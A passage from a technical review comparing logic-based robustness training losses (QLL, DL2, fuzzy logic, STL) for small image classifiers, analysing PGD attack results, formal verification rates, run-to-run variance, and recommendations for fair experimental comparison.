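| DL2 | 97.1 | 84.5 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| QLL | 96.1 | 95.9 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

When PGD attacks each network using its own logic's loss, the fuzzy-logic networks look almost completely robust and the QLL networks come last. But the verifier proved label constancy for 46.0% of the images on the QLL networks and for none on the fuzzy-logic networks. The fuzzy-logic losses give PGD too little gradient to find violations that it finds on almost every image with the QLL loss. Security figures therefore depend on the attack as well as the network, so networks need to be tested with the same strong attack to be comparable.

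Flinkow and colleagues also write that the gap between security and satisfaction is consistently smaller for QLL, but this too depends on the attack. On digits, the gap is 22 points for QLL and 60 for DL2 with each network's own attack, but 22 and 13 with the common attack.

#### How much the runs varied

The standard deviation across the five runs was 23.2 points for QLL and 21.6 for DL2. DL2's standard deviation is about twice its average of 10.4%. Since no run can be below 0%, one run must have reached about 49%, while the other four added up to about 3%. DL2 can produce a network as robust as the average QLL network, but it did so in only one of five runs.

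The difference between the two averages is 35.6 points, about two and a half times its standard error. That is reasonable evidence that QLL is better on this task, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

Timeouts do not overturn the order. If every unfinished DL2 query had ended in a proof, the DL2 average would be 36.8%, still below the 46.0% that QLL achieved without counting any timeouts. The common attack limits DL2 further, to about 23%, since a seed with a known violation cannot have a proof. (The attack figures cover the whole test set and the proofs only a subset, so the comparison is approximate.)

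On Fashion-MNIST, also with ε = 0.2, verified label constancy was 23.2% for QLL (standard deviation 9.6 points) and 0% for DL2, STL and ordinary training. Timeouts left 12.0% of DL2 queries unresolved.

#### The bound on a single logit

For the lower bound on the correct class's logit, QLL and STL both reached 93.4% on digits, compared with 24.2% for DL2 and 2.0% for ordinary training. On clothing they reached 99.0%, compared with 15.2% and 0%. Prediction accuracy fell by less than one point. QLL and STL turn this single comparison into the same loss, so their identical figures count as one result.

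On digits, the verified rate was 93.4% for the logit bound and 46.0% for label constancy, but most of this gap comes from the radius, which was 0.1 for the logit bound and 0.2 for label constancy. When the researchers verified the label constancy networks at 0.1, half their training radius, QLL reached 88.2%. On clothing, where both radii were 0.2, the gap remains, at 99.0% to 23.2%. Even that gap is little evidence about robustness, because raising all logits equally can satisfy the bound.

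#### A weaker label property

Flinkow and colleagues also tested a property that forbids only confusions between clothing and footwear. Label constancy at the same radius implies this property. With ε = 0.1, the verifier proved it for 97.4% of the images with the best QLL setting, 31.0% with DL2 and 19.0% with ordinary training. Prediction accuracy was 84.4% for that QLL setting and 87.4% for ordinary training.

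The 19.0% for ordinary training had a standard deviation of 0, which is surprising for five separately trained networks. The likely reason is that the property's formula leaves out two of the ten classes, trousers and bags, so images in these classes pass automatically. They make up 20% of the test set, and 19 of them in a subset of 100 would produce exactly this figure. In that case, the ordinary networks passed on none of the other images, DL2 on about 15% and QLL on about 97%.

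### Which effects have a second source

These later experiments checked each network only for the robustness property it was trained for, except for the ordinary networks used for comparison. In the table, 2021 refers to the verified results of Casadio and colleagues, 2026 to those of Flinkow and colleagues, and 2025 to the framework of Flinkow and colleagues, which used attacks and random points but no verifier. "Minimum score" covers the bounds on clamped scores and logits.

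| Trained for | Label constancy checked | Minimum score checked | Output similarity checked | Lipschitz robustness checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 2021, 2026 | 2026 | 2021, 2025 | 2021, 2025 |
| Label constancy | 2026 | – | – | – |
| Minimum score | 2021 | 2026 | 2021 | 2021 |
| Output similarity | 2021 | – | 2021, 2025 | 2021 |
| Lipschitz robustness | 2021 | – | 2021 | 2021, 2025 |

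Two findings have support from more than one experiment. The first is that ordinary training gives almost no provable robustness at these radii. On clothing with ε = 0.1, Casadio and colleagues proved label constancy for 1.5% of the images, and in 2026 Flinkow and colleagues, using a different architecture and five runs, proved it for none. The second is that training for a property usually improves that property. The evidence for this is weaker for Lipschitz robustness than for output similarity, because the gain appeared under attack on the drone controller but never in a proof.

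The 2025 drone result also appears to come from a small test. Its percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the researchers tested 64 inputs. If so, the difference between 72% for DL2 and 94% for fuzzy logic is 14 inputs. For the digit network, they reported the best of the last ten training epochs, chosen using the same test-set measures they published. This makes the results look slightly better than they would on new data.

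All verified evidence that training for one property helps another comes from the 2021 experiment. Lipschitz training increased output similarity on both datasets, but the thresholds were mismatched. Label constancy also increased, by a large amount on clothing and a small amount on traffic signs. The 2025 paper repeats that one kind of robustness need not bring another, but it cites Casadio and colleagues for this and adds no new test.

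It is also unclear whether label constancy is better achieved by training for it directly or with a Lipschitz loss. At radius 0.1 on clothing images, the 2021 Lipschitz network reached 34% label constancy. The DL2 networks that Flinkow and colleagues trained for label constancy averaged 6.2% at the same radius, but another 34.4% of their queries timed out, and the architectures and training radii also differed.

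### How to run a fair comparison

The output-similarity threshold δ should equal Lε, so that it and the Lipschitz bound allow the same output change at the edge of the ball. With ε = 0.1 and L = 10, that means δ = 1. Researchers can then test whether limiting change in proportion to distance helps, by comparing networks whose constraints differ only in how much change they allow closer to the seed. The minimum-confidence threshold should apply to softmax probabilities or, if the verifier cannot handle softmax, to a logit margin that guarantees the required probability.

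The scores also need a common scale. One way to get this is to divide each network's logits by its median margin on correctly classified seeds before setting δ and L. Label constancy should always be checked as well, since rescaling cannot affect it.

Each robustness loss needs its own weight relative to the prediction loss, because a weight of 0.2 can strongly enforce one property and barely affect another. Researchers should tune each weight with equal effort on separate validation images, and either compare networks at similar prediction accuracy or show the whole trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The accuracy should be measured on the verified network, not on a larger network of the same type.

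Several training runs are essential because the standard deviation between runs is 23 points. Five runs leave a standard error of about 10 points in the average, and reducing it to 5 would take about 22 runs. Checking more images helps less, because with 200 images the sampling error for a single network is already about 3.5 points. The individual results should be published as well, since an average of 10.4% doesn't show that one DL2 run succeeded and four failed.

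Future experiments should test every network, including those from ordinary and adversarial training, against every property, with the same images, attack and time limit. They should report proofs, counterexamples and timeouts separately, and leave out or mark the seeds that pass automatically. This takes a lot of computation even for tiny networks. In the 2026 experiments, training took almost four days of computing time and verification almost nine. A smaller first step would be to repeat only the 2021 clothing experiment, with δ = 1 and ten runs per network, which would already test its main conclusion.
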